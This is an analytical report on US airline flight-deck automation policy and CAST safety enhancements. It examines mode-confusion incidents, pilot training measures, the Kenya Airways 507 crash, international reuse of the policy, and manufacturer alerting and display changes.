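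Several airlines number the levels from 1 to 4. At level 4 the autopilot follows the path stored in the flight management system, and at level 3 it follows targets that the pilots set on the control panel. At level 2 a pilot flies by hand, perhaps with help from the autothrottle and the flight director, which displays steering commands. At level 1 all of this automation is off. A pilot whose flight management system is taking the aircraft the wrong way would first select a heading or altitude on the control panel. If that failed, the pilot would disconnect the automation and fly by hand.

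Moving down a level helps because fewer targets are hidden from the crew. In the Airbus descent described earlier, the computer deleted a stored altitude restriction and the crew did not notice. If the crew had set 13,000 feet and a suitable rate of descent on the control panel, changing the runway in the computer would not have altered either target. But the pilots would have had to work out for themselves when to start descending and how fast.

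The team grouped its recommendations under seven topics:

- **Philosophy:** The airline explains its general approach, starting with "fly the airplane", and warns pilots not to rely on automation so much that their flying skills fade.
- **Levels of automation:** Pilots choose the level to suit the task and the time available. They avoid programming the computer during critical phases of flight, and the pilot flying may always choose to fly by hand.
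- **Situational awareness:** Both pilots know which modes are active and which are waiting to take over, and at least one watches the actual flight path.
- **Communication and coordination:** Pilots announce mode changes and speak up before making an input that alters the flight path.
- **Verification:** After an input, pilots check on the main displays that the aircraft has accepted it. They should be able to say which mode and target they have set for now and which come next.
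- **Monitoring:** Pilots compare the aircraft's attitude, speed and path with what they expected, and they keep an eye on each other's actions.
- **Workload and system use:** The airline makes clear who controls the aircraft in which conditions and encourages hand flying when conditions permit.

For everyday use, the team recommended either of two short routines that airlines had already developed. In the first, CAMI, the pilot flying *confirms* an input to the flight management system with the other pilot, *activates* it, *monitors* the mode annunciations and *intervenes* if necessary. In the second, VVM, both pilots *verbalize*, *verify* and *monitor*.

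Both routines are easy to teach, but a pilot can read out a mode correctly without knowing what it will do. An advisory committee on airline training later argued, in a paper on the FAA website, that pilots needed to understand what a mode would do and anticipate the next one, and that calling out modes was not the main concern. The SE-30 team also wanted pilots to understand how modes follow one another and how the autopilot and autothrottle work together, though a policy can only tell the airline to teach this.

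An incident with an Airbus A319 shows why the team warned against using more automation to solve an automation problem. On approach at about 220 knots, the first officer accidentally lifted the thrust levers out of their normal position and put them back. Thrust rose, and the aircraft accelerated past 230 knots, the limit for its flap setting. The captain pulled the speed knob to reset the autothrust, but this didn't work. He was about to pull the thrust levers back by hand when he tried the autothrust button, which worked, but by then the aircraft was flying at 300 to 310 knots. The experts criticized his first attempt for relying on more automation. They also suspected that his airline had a policy of always using autothrust, and that this made its pilots reluctant to intervene.

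Reverting to manual control can also be dangerous. In another incident, the captain of a Boeing 767 was too high on approach and switched off both the autopilot and the autothrottle, as he had learned to do on the older 727. He forgot to add power by hand, and the crew got a stall warning at 3,000 feet. He admitted that he had become more used to the autothrottle than he realized. The principle therefore depends on pilots staying in practice, but only seven of the 17 carriers had a statement encouraging manual flying.

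One detailed recommendation also fits poorly with the central principle. If the autopilot disconnects without a command from the crew, the policy advises pilots to engage the second autopilot immediately to reduce their workload. That may be sensible when one autopilot has simply failed, but if the crew does not know why it disconnected, they are adding automation to a situation they do not understand.

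### Applying the policy to a Boeing 737 incident

A Boeing 737-300 was cruising at 28,000 feet, restricted to 280 knots. A controller lifted the restriction and cleared the crew to descend to 24,000 feet whenever they wished. The captain, who was monitoring, set 24,000 feet in the altitude window. The first officer, who was flying, wanted to speed up but not descend yet, because the planned descent was still about 80 miles ahead. He switched off the vertical guidance from the flight management system and set 300 knots, expecting the autopilot to hold 28,000 feet until he chose a descent mode.

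Instead, the autopilot changed to control wheel steering, a mode that holds whatever attitude the aircraft has when the pilot releases the controls. The autothrottle added power to reach 300 knots, and the aircraft began to climb. No altitude alert sounded, because it now depended on the new altitude in the window. Both pilots had turned to their charts. After about 30 seconds, the captain asked the first officer whether he knew they were in control wheel steering. The first officer immediately disconnected the autopilot and autothrottle and started down to 24,000 feet.

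Under the model policy, the first officer would have announced what he was about to do and what he expected: vertical guidance off, 300 knots, staying level. The captain could then have compared the plan with the result. (CAMI's "confirm" step covers only the flight management system, but the communication topic has a similar rule for any input that alters the flight path.) The "monitor" step would probably have made the biggest difference. If either pilot had checked the annunciations before reaching for a chart, he would have seen control wheel steering where the first officer expected altitude hold. The first officer did carry out the last step, intervention, by reverting to direct control, as the policy recommends.

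The policy would not have taught the pilot why the mode had changed. He had flown this type of 737 for more than four years but was not prepared for the change. The next day he repeated the inputs in a different aircraft and got the same result. The experts recommended a more specific rule, that pilots should select the mode they want instead of merely switching off the one they do not want. They also asked for training on control wheel steering. A general policy for all airlines and aircraft cannot contain every such rule, so its value depends on how well each airline fills in the details.

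Another 737-300 crew among the 50 had the same problem while an aircraft was approaching 1,000 feet above them. Everyone in the cockpit was watching the traffic as their own aircraft climbed toward it, and the other pilot reported that they had come within 500 feet. The captain blamed a bad computer program. The experts said the system had worked as designed, but they listed the design of control wheel steering as a contributing factor in both incidents.

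### How well the evidence supports the policy

These accounts are good evidence of how pilots lose track of the automation, but much weaker evidence that the policy would prevent it. ASRS reports cannot show how often a problem occurs, and the team studied only flights on which something had gone wrong. Crews had not followed CAMI in 28 of the 30 incidents to which it applied, but the team did not check how often crews skip it on uneventful flights. If they skip it just as often on those flights, skipping it does not explain the incidents. The team described the practices in its policy as "known to be effective" but published no comparison of crews or airlines with and without them.

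The team also compared every crew with a single list drawn from all the airlines, rather than with its own airline's policy. A failure in the gap analysis could therefore mean that the airline had never given the instruction or that the pilots had ignored it. A better policy could help in the first case but would do little in the second. For example, a 737 crew approaching in poor visibility got a "pull up" warning 200 feet above the ground and landed, although both pilots said in their reports that they knew the airline's procedures called for a go-around.

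The airline and manufacturer experts also had doubts. They considered whether a change of policy or procedure could address the problem in 23 of the incidents. They offered a suggestion or comment in 13 cases, wrote "none" in five, and left the question open in the other five. In one of the 13, a Boeing 777 captain had accidentally switched on the autopilot during the takeoff roll, and the first officer had to pull hard to get the nose up. The experts thought a procedure could help but might not be the best solution, and they suggested designing the autopilot so that it could not engage on the ground.

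The two control wheel steering incidents are also a rough test of how consistent the scoring was, because the pilots made much the same inputs and got the same result. The reviewers marked both mode awareness and CAMI as failures for the crew that came close to another aircraft. They marked both as not applicable for the other crew, although the experts had written that better mode awareness would have prevented that incident. "Not applicable" is defensible for CAMI, since neither pilot was programming the flight management system, but then both crews should have received that mark. The exact percentages in the gap analysis therefore deserve little weight.

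The team also overstated one of its findings. It wrote that in all 50 cases the pilots could not promptly return the aircraft to the desired flight path. Yet in one incident, an A319 began to climb by itself on approach, and the first officer disconnected the autopilot and quickly brought it back down. The experts noted that the crew had "trapped" the error. In another, a 777 leveled off 150 feet too high and lost speed, and the crew took manual control and corrected both problems. The experts rated the risk as low and could not name any action that would have prevented the incident.

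Some of the 50 had little to do with mode confusion. A first officer on a regional jet without an autothrottle reduced power, turned away from the instruments to talk to a flight attendant and let the speed fall nearly to stall speed. On a 767, the navigation system was off by 28 nautical miles after takeoff.

The main text describes the 480 records as "incident and accident reports" and names several databases, but according to the appendix on methods, all 480 came from ASRS because most of the few suitable records elsewhere were too old or too fragmentary. All 50 flights in the detailed study ended safely. CAST wanted to reduce loss-of-control accidents, so it had to assume that the same mistakes lead to crashes. This assumption is plausible because mode confusion had appeared in the accidents CAST studied earlier, but the 50 reports are not a test of it.

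The number of airlines is also uncertain. The main text and the methods appendix refer to 16 carriers, but the table has columns for 17, and the team did not explain the difference. It matters little for the result, because removing any one carrier would leave the share of entries between 27 and 30 percent.

A more serious problem is that five of the 50 incidents, including the Airbus descent, may predate the search period. The team gave no dates for individual reports, but these five have ASRS numbers between 265962 and 299148, while the other 45 have numbers between 475218 and 678219. If the numbers follow the order of arrival and the 45 reports cover the whole period from 2000 to 2006, ASRS used about 29,000 numbers a year. The five would then date from the early or middle 1990s, well before the search period and even longer before the "preceding 5 years" that the main text gives for the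 50 cases. Old reports can still illustrate how pilots get confused, but manufacturers may have changed the software since, and the experts noted such a correction for the A319 that climbed by itself.

The advice to fly the aircraft first and diagnose later is still reasonable. Airlines can adopt it easily, and many of the pilots reached the same conclusion in their own reports. But it is based on expert judgment about how the incidents unfolded rather than a measured reduction in errors.

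### How other authorities reused the policy

Aviation authorities outside the United States began to copy the policy within about two years. *Flight Deck Automation Policy* (2010), a bulletin from the European Union's aviation safety agency, EASA, recommended that airlines write an automation policy covering the seven topics, with "fly the airplane" as its core philosophy. It also recommended that they work with aircraft manufacturers on the policy and train staff on it regularly. The bulletin was not mandatory, but European regulations already called for a policy on autopilot and autothrottle use in each airline's operations manual, and airlines could draw on the American text to write it.

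EASA (2015) later revised the bulletin to widen its scope and reflect new regulatory material. For *Automation Policy* (2013), EASA staff had already used the bulletin as one of their sources for identifying problems between crews and automation. EASA's *Manual Flight Training and Operations* (2025) still lists it as a reference.

In September 2012 the Regional Aviation Safety Group for Pan America, which works under ICAO, turned the Commercial Aviation Safety Team (CAST) policy into a model circular, with blanks for each national authority's name, date and signature. The group hoped to reduce loss of control, the most common type of accident in the region over the previous ten years. It repeated CAST's findings almost word for word, including the claim about all 50 cases, and described them as coming "from the last 5 years of data", although the search had ended with 2006.

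Ten years later, in November 2022, the group reissued the Commercial Aviation Safety Team policy because recent studies suggested that the problem was "still present to some degree". The group did not report how many airlines had adopted the first version, so the problem may have persisted because the policy did not work or because airlines did not use it.

ICAO's Asia-Pacific office offered a similar template, also taken from the Commercial Aviation Safety Team report. The office added the old pilots' rule to "aviate, navigate, and communicate", in that order, and some advice on when to re-engage the automation. Sri Lanka issued this version of the policy as a general directive in July 2016. On the cover page, the head of its aviation authority warned airlines that not complying with such a directive was an offense. The attached text, however, describes itself as information and guidance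 that does not create or change any requirement, which leaves unclear what an airline had to do to comply. Fiji's authority issued a circular in January 2018 with the same title and opening as the team's report.

Singapore gave the policy a clearer legal role. Its aviation authority included the Commercial Aviation Safety Team text in an advisory circular that took effect in October 2018 and replaced an earlier one. An airline may use the circular to show that it complies with a specific regulation, though the authority accepts that other approaches may also be proper. The copy is close enough to include a misprint from 2008 that uses the abbreviation for lateral navigation for vertical navigation as well.

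*Guidance Material for Mode Awareness and Energy State Management* (2023), from Thailand's civil aviation authority (CAAT), cites only one foreign source, the Singapore circular. It also contains the "aviate, navigate, and communicate" rule from the Asia-Pacific template. CAAT kept the seven topics and both routines but left out the 50 incidents, the two root causes and any mention of CAST. An airline that reads only this version cannot see how limited the original evidence was, or that the European, Pan-American and Singaporean versions all come from the same study. The Thai text also omits the advice not to solve an automation problem from the same level of automation, and its statement of purpose has "emergency state management" instead of "energy state management".

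## What training did the team ask for after its second study of lost control?

In August 2010, ten years after its first study of loss of control, CAST chartered an analysis team to examine the problem again. The team studied airplane state awareness, the crew's knowledge of the aircraft's attitude (pitch and bank) and energy state. As a result, CAST asked US airlines for more realistic simulator training, clearer duties for the monitoring pilot, and checks on whether crews followed standard procedures.

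Loss of control was still one of the largest categories of fatal airline accidents. Half of those between 2001 and 2010 involved a crew that had lost track of the airplane's attitude or energy, according to CAST's *Effective Upset Prevention and Recovery Training (UPRT), Including Approach-to-Stall* (2018). The share was higher for jets alone. Andjorin (2015), in *Loss of Control Due to Flight Crew Loss of Airplane State Awareness*, counts 13 such cases among the 18 fatal loss-of-control accidents to jets between 2003 and 2012, with 1,270 deaths.

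Over about 20 years, warning systems and training had helped halve the number of crashes into terrain. Michael Snow, a Boeing human performance specialist who co-chaired the analysis team, thought no single warning system could do the same for loss of control because its causes were too varied (Rosenkrans, *Airplane State Awareness*, 2015).

### The 18 events and their themes

The experts picked 30 accidents and incidents from 1998 to 2010 that best showed crews losing awareness and not regaining it. They then analyzed 18 of these in detail, 13 accidents and five incidents. These are not the 18 jet accidents above, although some later accounts mix the two groups. In nine events the crew lost track of the aircraft's attitude, and in the other nine they did not notice its energy state falling. Fourteen of the 18 were non-US events.

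Working from official accident reports, the team found 12 recurring themes.

| Theme | Events (of 18) |
|---|---|
| Distraction | 18 |
| Ineffective alerting | 18 |
| No outside visual references (night or cloud) | 17 |
| Poor crew resource management | 16 |
| Confusion about automation | 14 |
| Inappropriate control actions | 12 |
| Safety culture | 12 |
| Training | 9 |
| Knowledge of aircraft systems | 7 |
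| Crew impairment, mostly fatigue | 7 |
| Aircraft maintenance | 6 |
| Invalid data from sensors | 5 |

Crew resource management is the way pilots share tasks, communicate and correct each other. Every event involved at least six of the themes, and the 2008 crash of an Aeroflot-Nord 737 involved 11. The team also found that crews in 15 events had not adequately followed standard procedures.

Some of the published counts differ. Snow said that confusion about automation occurred in "roughly two-thirds" of the events, but 14 of 18 is 78 percent. CAST counted 16 events with attention problems in its research plan on attention, while the table of themes lists distraction in all 18. The count of 16 may reflect a narrower definition.

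Mumaw, Billman and Feary (2019) looked more closely at the automation cases in a paper for NASA, *Factors that Influenced Airplane State Awareness Accidents and Incidents*. A Provincial Airlines crew climbed in vertical speed mode, which does not manage airspeed on that aircraft, and the aircraft slowed as its nose rose. On a Thomsonfly 737, the autothrottle failed during an approach and the pilot did not notice. In six events, the autopilot trimmed the aircraft nose-up toward a stall because it was holding a path or an altitude while the speed fell. Mumaw and colleagues concluded that confusion about the automation led directly to the loss of awareness in most of the 14 cases.

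Snow said crews were distracted for six to 40 seconds, and that the team could usually hear the cause on the cockpit recording. But as in the SE-30 study, the team had no uneventful flights for comparison, so the counts do not show how much each theme raises the risk.

### What CAST asked airlines to do

The implementation team worked from March 2012 to June 2013. It grouped 81 high-scoring interventions into 11 safety enhancements covering training, airline operations and aircraft design. It also proposed further research and feasibility studies. CAST adopted the main training and procedure measures in August 2013.

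| Enhancement | Main request | Lead organizations | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| SE 194 | Review standard procedures and find out why crews do not follow them | Airlines for America | Closed April 2022 |
| SE 195 | Check the quality of pilot training, especially from outside providers | Regional Airline Association | Closed February 2017 |
| SE 196 | Train for stalls and upsets in realistic scenarios | Aerospace Industries Association, Regional Airline Association, FAA | Closed April 2017 |
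| SE 197 | Put control of the aircraft first in non-normal situations | National Air Carrier Association | Closed February 2017 |
| SE 198 | Train for go-arounds in realistic scenarios | FAA, for the guidance | Completed |
| SE 199 | Improve crew resource management and define the monitoring pilot's duties | FAA, Airlines for America | Closed April 2022 |
| SE 211 | Research how to train pilots to manage their attention | NASA | Closed October 2018 |

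SE 194 relates most directly to everyday use of automation. According to CAST's *Standard Operating Procedures (SOP) Effectiveness and Adherence* (2022), airlines were first to review their procedures by August 2014, with attention to risky operations such as unstable approaches and "automation interaction". By October 2016, they were to measure how well crews followed the procedures, using cockpit observers, pilot surveys and flight data. Finally, they were to improve procedures that crews often ignored and train pilots in the reasons for them. CAST moved the deadline for this last step from June 2017 to October 2018 and closed the step in April 2022.

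SE 196 covers what pilots should do once they have missed the problem. By June 2016, airlines were to revise their training for an approaching stall to teach pilots that the most important response is to reduce the angle of attack, the angle at which the wing meets the air, even if the aircraft loses height. One proposed scenario has the autopilot engaged in vertical speed mode near the aircraft's maximum altitude, much like the Provincial incident. Others include a failed airspeed sensor and a roll too slow for the pilots to feel. The FAA published guidance on upset training, and airlines had until August 2016 to revise their courses to follow it. Manufacturers also had to check whether simulators could reproduce the scenarios realistically, and update the simulators where feasible.

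The 2005 West Caribbean crash in Venezuela, which killed 160 people, shows why CAST thought crews needed this training. The crew of an MD-82 used vertical speed mode to climb to 33,000 feet, losing airspeed on the way. They then engaged altitude hold and turned to other tasks. Over about ten minutes the aircraft slowed until the stall warning sounded. The captain pulled back on the controls, which made the stall worse, and seems to have believed the engines had failed. The first officer recognized the stall and said so, but did not take control.

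SE 197 addresses the captain's priorities in such a case. CAST's *Policy/Training for Non-Normal Situations* (2018) calls for pilots to establish stable flight first, then divide the tasks, identify the problem, choose the right checklist and decide when to carry it out. This resembles the advice in SE-30 to fly the aircraft first and look for the cause later, but it covers any abnormal situation, not only trouble with automation. Airlines had to publish the policy in 2014 and train all their pilots in it by August 2016.

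SE 199 addresses the first officer's part. CAST's *Enhanced Crew Resource Management (CRM) Training* (2022) describes a "progressive strategy of intervention" in which the monitoring pilot points out the deviation, then suggests a correction, and finally takes over if necessary to prevent an accident. Airlines were to have crews practice this in simulator scenarios where the flying pilot loses awareness of attitude or energy. The FAA published guidance on the monitoring pilot's duties in January 2017, and airlines had until August 2019 to train everyone. CAST closed the training action in April 2022 based on the feedback it had received by then.

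The other two training measures have less to do with modes. CAST's *Flightcrew Training Verification and Validation* (2018) explains that, for SE 195, airlines had to check that instructors were qualified and visit any outside firms that trained their pilots. In several of the 18 events, crews had not responded as trained.

SE 198 covers go-arounds because four of the events happened during go-arounds. FAA's *Scenario-Based Go-Around Training*, a safety alert, encourages airlines to practice them in realistic situations but allows other methods. SKYbrary's *SE198* (2022) lists the measure as completed. SKYbrary's *SE236* (2024) lists a later enhancement on go-around decisions, which builds on the same alert, as still underway.

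CAST estimated the cost of SE 194 at $18.7 million and that of SE 197 at only $1.2 million. For SE 194, SE 196, SE 197 and SE 199, it assumed that airlines would improve existing courses without adding any training time. That made the measures easier to accept, but an airline that introduced a new scenario would have to shorten or drop something else, and CAST did not specify what. (A binding FAA rule also came to require stall and upset training, with a compliance date in March 2019.)

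### Applying the training to Kenya Airways Flight 507

Kenya Airways Flight 507, a Boeing 737-800, took off from Douala, Cameroon, just after midnight on 5 May 2007 amid thunderstorms. The captain, who was flying, had 8,682 hours of experience, and the first officer had 831. The airline had not trained either pilot in recovering from unusual attitudes or in spatial disorientation, in which a pilot's senses give a false impression of the aircraft's position. The first officer also had not yet taken crew resource management training.

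The aircraft tended to roll right, and at first the captain corrected this with small movements of the control wheel. At about 1,000 feet he stopped correcting. Thirteen seconds later he said "OK, command", the phrase for engaging the autopilot, but the autopilot did not engage and the first officer did not reply. The aircraft was already banked 11 degrees to the right.

For the next 40 seconds, the crew tried to steer around the weather with the heading selector, which had no effect without the autopilot. They could not feel the bank increasing. In a deliberate level turn, the wings must produce more lift, so the pilots feel heavier by a factor of 1/cos(bank angle), about 1.2 at 35 degrees and 2 at 60 degrees. Here the load on them stayed at its normal value of 1, so the analysis team inferred that the captain had not intended to turn.

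An alert sounded when the bank reached 35 degrees. The captain turned the wheel right, left and right again, but mostly right, which steepened the bank. The crew then engaged the autopilot, but the force on the wheel put it into control wheel steering, the same mode that had surprised two 737 crews in the SE-30 study. The first officer told the captain to go right, then corrected himself and said left. By then the captain was rolling right while the first officer rolled left. The bank reached 115 degrees, and all 114 people aboard died in the crash.

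Several of CAST's measures apply to this accident. An airline reviewing its procedures under SE 194 could require that whenever one pilot engages the autopilot, the other checks the annunciation and replies. That check would probably have been the best chance to prevent the accident, since the bank was still only 11 degrees. SE 196 includes the slow, unnoticed roll among its scenarios and would also give the captain practice in rolling the right way out of a steep bank. Under SE 199, the first officer would learn to speak up early and to take control with a clear handover, so that the two pilots would not work against each other.

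A better syllabus, though, could have helped the first officer only if he had taken the course before the flight, and CAST's members did not control training at Kenya Airways. They could apply the lessons at US airlines and recommend them abroad, but most of the events in the study had happened to crews over whom the program had no direct authority.

### How much of the automation problem the training covered

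CAST expected the 11 enhancements, including those for new aircraft, to reduce the US risk of these accidents by about 70 percent by 2018 and 80 percent by 2025. Most of the reduction was to come from training and airline operations, according to the team's 2014 report. The 2018 figure looks optimistic, because even the original deadline for the training under SE 199 was the last day of that year.

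The enhancements also covered some themes much better than others. Andjorin's chart of the 18 events after the 11 enhancements has no marks for crew resource management. It still has marks for confusion about automation in nine of the 14 events where that was a problem, for distraction in ten of 18, and for knowledge of aircraft systems in all seven. The chart has no explanation of the marks, but they almost certainly indicate gaps. If they indicated coverage, the new training in crew resource management would have covered none of the events in which crew resource management was poor.

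A second chart, which adds the planned research, has no marks left for automation or distraction. So CAST seems to have relied on research for most of the automation problem, though that research had yet to produce a usable remedy. Its training measures were better suited to helping a crew recover from an upset, or helping one pilot correct the other, than to teaching pilots what a mode would do.

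### Whether pilots should call out mode changes

An advisory committee took up that gap in 2016. The Air Carrier Training Aviation Rulemaking Committee advises the FAA on airline training, and its members unanimously adopted FAA's *Recommendation 16-3* on mode awareness. The FAA had asked how crews could confirm mode changes and what the benefits and hazards of each method were. The committee described four approaches:

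- **Calling out every change:** This can keep both pilots aware of the modes if they think about what they are saying, but it adds work at busy times.
- **Pointing:** A pilot points to the new label on the display. This works even when the other pilot is briefly occupied, but crews can forget it when they are busy or distracted.
- **Checking silently:** Each pilot reads the display alone. The cockpit stays quiet, but nobody can tell whether the other pilot has looked.
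- **Combining methods:** Pilots call out unexpected or critical changes and handle routine ones by pointing or silent checks.

The committee thought combining methods might work better than using any single one. In trials, crews were more aware of modes when they called out every change. But airlines had found that pilots missed callouts when they were busy, and cockpit observers saw this too, especially near airports. Some crews also skipped callouts on purpose or developed their own habits. Several airlines had required both pilots to speak at every change but later dropped or relaxed the rule.

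The committee's example for an Airbus descent shows how a combination of callouts and silent checks could work. Air traffic control clears the crew to 5,000 feet. One pilot sets the altitude, points to it on the display and announces it, and the other checks it and repeats it. The flying pilot then announces the vertical mode selected, unless it is the usual descent mode, which both pilots verify without a callout. The crew makes another call 1,000 feet before leveling off and one when the autopilot begins to capture the altitude, but only silently checks the final change to altitude hold.

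This procedure saves the crew's attention for unusual or critical changes. It would have drawn attention to the vertical speed mode in the Provincial incident, unless the airline treated that mode as standard for a climb. The pilots would still have needed to know that the mode did not manage their speed. The committee therefore also recommended that airlines teach modes well enough for pilots to anticipate the next change, and that pilots practice unexpected changes in the simulator.

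Callouts can also be wrong. In the Kenya crash, the captain made one, but the autopilot had not engaged. A callout helps only if the pilot reads the mode from the display after selecting it, or if the other pilot checks the display.

### Evidence that the training works

The trials of callouts are the most direct evidence that a crew procedure can improve mode awareness, but the committee does not say how many crews took part or how much mode awareness improved. It describes the research on callouts as mixed. The trials also do not show whether a course still improves mode awareness on an ordinary flight months later.

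CAST did not require airlines to show that crews noticed mode changes sooner in order to complete its measures. An airline finished its part of SE 196 when it had revised the training and put all its pilots through it. SE 194 and SE 199 went further by asking airlines to use flight data or pilots' reports to improve their procedures and courses, but neither required evidence that crews noticed mode changes sooner.

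SE 211 was meant to provide better evidence on attention. CAST's *Training for Attention Management* (2018) set aside $1 million for ways to detect lapses and $2.5 million for training scenarios. The research covered fixation on one task, diverted attention, startle or surprise, and the tendency to favor evidence for what one already believes.

NASA ran simulator studies in which pilots flew scenarios intended to cause such lapses. Sensors recorded physiological signals, and machine learning software used them to estimate each pilot's mental state from moment to moment. An instructor could then show pilots when their attention had narrowed or wandered, so that they might learn to recognize it themselves. According to *CAST SE211 Training for Attention Management Final Report* (Harrivel, Comstock and colleagues, 2021), the detection methods and scenarios had been tested in a motion simulator.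 The training methods were still concepts, and some of the experts who reviewed them raised concerns about privacy, comfort and the time such training would take.

These studies therefore tested whether instructors could produce and detect lapses of attention, but did not test whether training made pilots better at tracking modes. Harrivel and colleagues cite earlier research in which people improved their attention with practice, including a 1992 study that linked structured video game training to better ratings on flight checks. Pilots can therefore plausibly learn to manage their attention, but a pilot who pays close attention can still misunderstand a mode.

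Mumaw and colleagues considered teaching pilots more about how modes behave, but argued that accurate information on the display was more reliable than pilots' knowledge. They were assigned to study cockpit design, so they did not test the two approaches against each other. Their argument is still persuasive for cases like the Thomsonfly approach, where the pilot needed to notice that the autothrottle had stopped working. They suggested that the display show whether the automation is controlling airspeed and, if so, its target speed.

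## What did the team ask aircraft manufacturers to change?

CAST asked manufacturers to give new aircraft clearer displays, earlier alerts, and autopilots less likely to contribute to a loss of control. For aircraft already in service, it asked for much less, mainly studies of what manufacturers could add and one low airspeed alert that airlines could install. The first design measures came from the 2003 loss-of-control plan, and the rest followed the study of 18 events.

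### The 2003 measures for new designs

SE-32, which covers the autopilots and autothrottles of future aircraft, also had three aims concerning problems that the automation itself can cause. The automation should not leave the engines at such different power settings that the crew could lose control, and it should protect against low speed. The autopilot's internal checks should not switch the autopilot off while it is correctly returning the aircraft to its target.

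According to the Commercial Aviation Safety Team (CAST) plan, manufacturers promised only to monitor the draft rules and comment on them. The plan's indicators of success were the advisory committee's recommendations, the manufacturers' agreement that the new text met the committee's intent, and publication by the US and European regulators. CAST estimated the total cost at $200,000. None of the indicators measured how many aircraft had the new features, so the "completed" status in SKYbrary's *SE032* (2022) probably means only that the rules and guidance exist.

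SE-34 dealt with displays and alerts. The Loss of Control Joint Safety Implementation Team's *Implementation Plan for Display and Alerting Features in New Airplane Designs* (2003) lists 11 features, including an indication of the airspeed trend, a pitch limit mark, detection of disagreeing sensors, and symbols to help pilots recover from an unusual attitude. The team estimated the cost at $6.7 million. It wanted the FAA to recommend the features in its circular on electronic displays, which the agency revised in June 2007. The most modern cockpits already had most of these features, so for those aircraft the measure mainly formalized existing practice.

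Only one of the 11 features directly addresses mode changes. It would make the new label stand out, for example by blinking, changing color or appearing in a box. This is a weak remedy because pilots in the Boeing research often missed mode changes even with such a box.

The 2003 study also produced a proposal to address mode confusion in new aircraft types. The proposal called for logic that tolerates pilots' errors, an alert when the selected mode conflicts with the aircraft's energy, and a study of whether existing types could have the same features. The plans for SE-32 and SE-34 include neither the logic nor the alert. Their closest measure is low-speed protection, which acts once the speed is already falling. The proposed alert could warn a crew as soon as they selected a climb that the engines could not sustain.

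### Low airspeed alerts for aircraft in service

After the study of 18 events, CAST adopted 19 measures, seven of them on aircraft design. SE 192 concerns low airspeed, which contributed to eight of the events.

A crew that lets the airspeed fall too far will get a stall warning, often from a stick shaker that vibrates the control column. A low airspeed alert comes earlier. On one common design, an amber band on the speed display marks speeds too low for normal maneuvering, and the alert goes off when the speed has dropped 30 percent of the way into the band. If the band is 20 knots wide and the stick shaker starts at the bottom of it, the alert comes 14 knots above the speed that triggers the stick shaker. That gives the pilots 14 seconds to add thrust if the aircraft is losing one knot per second, or seven if it is losing two.

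In *Aviation Rulemaking Advisory Committee; Transport Airplane and Engine Issue Area* (2011), the FAA asked an advisory group of technical experts whether existing aircraft should have low-speed alerts. The group reported in March 2013 that about 36 percent of the world's roughly 24,000 airliners from American and European manufacturers were models with no alert before the stall warning. Another 10 percent had only a visual alert, which a distracted crew might miss. None of the aircraft in the low-speed incidents that CAST had studied had an alert that met current standards.

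CAST adopted SE 192 that August. The first action, described in CAST's *Design* (2023), relied on service bulletins, which are manufacturers' instructions for modifying aircraft already in use. The manufacturers' trade association was to identify existing bulletins for low airspeed alerts, and airlines were to carry them out by 31 March 2015. At least 1,000 US aircraft were eligible. CAST assumed that each needed only new software, which would take an hour to load during normal maintenance, and estimated the total cost at $300,000. It closed the action in April 2015.

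The first action covered only aircraft that already had a bulletin, however often crews of other models got too slow. In December 2018 CAST reopened the measure and added a second action for models whose flight data showed high rates of stall warnings from falling speed. JIMDAT, the group that tracks CAST's measures, was to list candidate models and work out suitable plans with their manufacturers and operators. Manufacturers would then have 12 months to develop and certify a modification, and airlines would have 24 months to install it.

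The original deadline of June 2022 slipped to 31 December 2023. SKYbrary's *SE192* (2023) still listed the measure as underway in September 2026, though the page had not been updated since June 2023. The delay may be partly due to JIMDAT's rule that it can present a plan to CAST only if the manufacturer, suppliers and airlines concerned find it acceptable, which lets any of them block it.

An alert also does not guarantee a recovery. Asiana Flight 214 crashed on approach to San Francisco on 6 July 2013, less than a month before CAST adopted SE 192. The aircraft's low airspeed alert drew the crew's attention to the problem too late. *Low Energy Alerting* (2021), by the Avionics Systems Harmonization Working Group, therefore recommended a rule requiring an alert that takes account of height and thrust as well as speed, either alone or combined with automatic protection. The FAA had asked the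 group only about new designs, so the recommendation does not cover aircraft like the one that crashed.

### Bank angle and attitude in new types

Excessive bank contributed to six of the accidents that CAST studied. The resulting measures apply mostly to future aircraft. For existing types, CAST asked manufacturers to study what was feasible.

| Measure | Aircraft covered | Request | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
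| SE 192 | In service | Install low airspeed alerts | First action closed, second listed as underway |
| SE 201 | New programs and major redesigns of the cockpit electronics | Bank angle alerts with recovery guidance | Completed |
| SE 202 | New fly-by-wire programs and major redesigns of the flight controls | Protection against excessive bank | Completed |
| SE 204 | Existing types without fly-by-wire | Study which features manufacturers could add | Studies of low airspeed and bank alerts completed |
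| SE 208 | None specified | Research on awareness of aircraft systems | Completed |

In the Kenya Airways crash, recovery guidance under SE 201 would have shown the captain which way to roll when the bank alert sounded. SE 202 goes further by having the flight controls limit the bank. This works only on fly-by-wire aircraft, in which computers pass the pilot's inputs to the control surfaces, and the 737 that crashed had conventional controls.

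CAST applied SE 202 to programs launched after 1 January 2015, but that date does not commit manufacturers to deliver a protected aircraft by any particular time. SE 201 covers a new version of an existing aircraft only if the manufacturer redesigns the cockpit electronics, according to SKYbrary's *SE201* (2022). A manufacturer that keeps the old cockpit, perhaps to save airlines the cost of retraining, has no commitment to add the alert.

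"Completed" is also a loose term for measures about aircraft that may not exist yet. It most likely means that manufacturers have accepted the measure, not that airlines are flying with the equipment. SKYbrary's *SE117* (2022) even lists an abandoned human factors project as completed because later measures superseded it.

In SE 204, CAST asked manufacturers to find out which features they could add to existing types that lack fly-by-wire. SKYbrary's *SE204* reports that manufacturers have finished the studies of low airspeed and bank alerts for types in production or development. In SE 205, CAST asked for similar studies of types no longer in production. It thought the features could have made the accidents significantly less likely, but it left their installation to later measures, for models where the studies showed they were feasible.

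In another measure, SE 200, CAST asked manufacturers to give pilots a computer-generated view of the outside world as it would look on a clear day, because crews in nearly all the events had no outside visual references. The technology needed more work, and CAST asked NASA to help define minimum performance standards for it.

### NASA's research

NASA researchers built a version of this display that stays in the pilot's main field of view. The idea is that sight usually overrides the false sensations of balance that cause spatial disorientation, so a pilot who always sees a horizon should be less likely to misjudge the aircraft's bank.

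SE 208 dealt with awareness of the aircraft's systems, which was lacking in 15 of the 18 events. According to SKYbrary's *SE208* (2025), CAST wanted displays to show what the automation is doing, what it will do next, and the sensor data it is using. It also wanted alerts that escalate if the crew does not deal with them, and alerts for unusual autopilot inputs, including changes of trim. The autopilot alerts would have been useful in the six events described earlier in which the autopilot trimmed the aircraft toward a stall.

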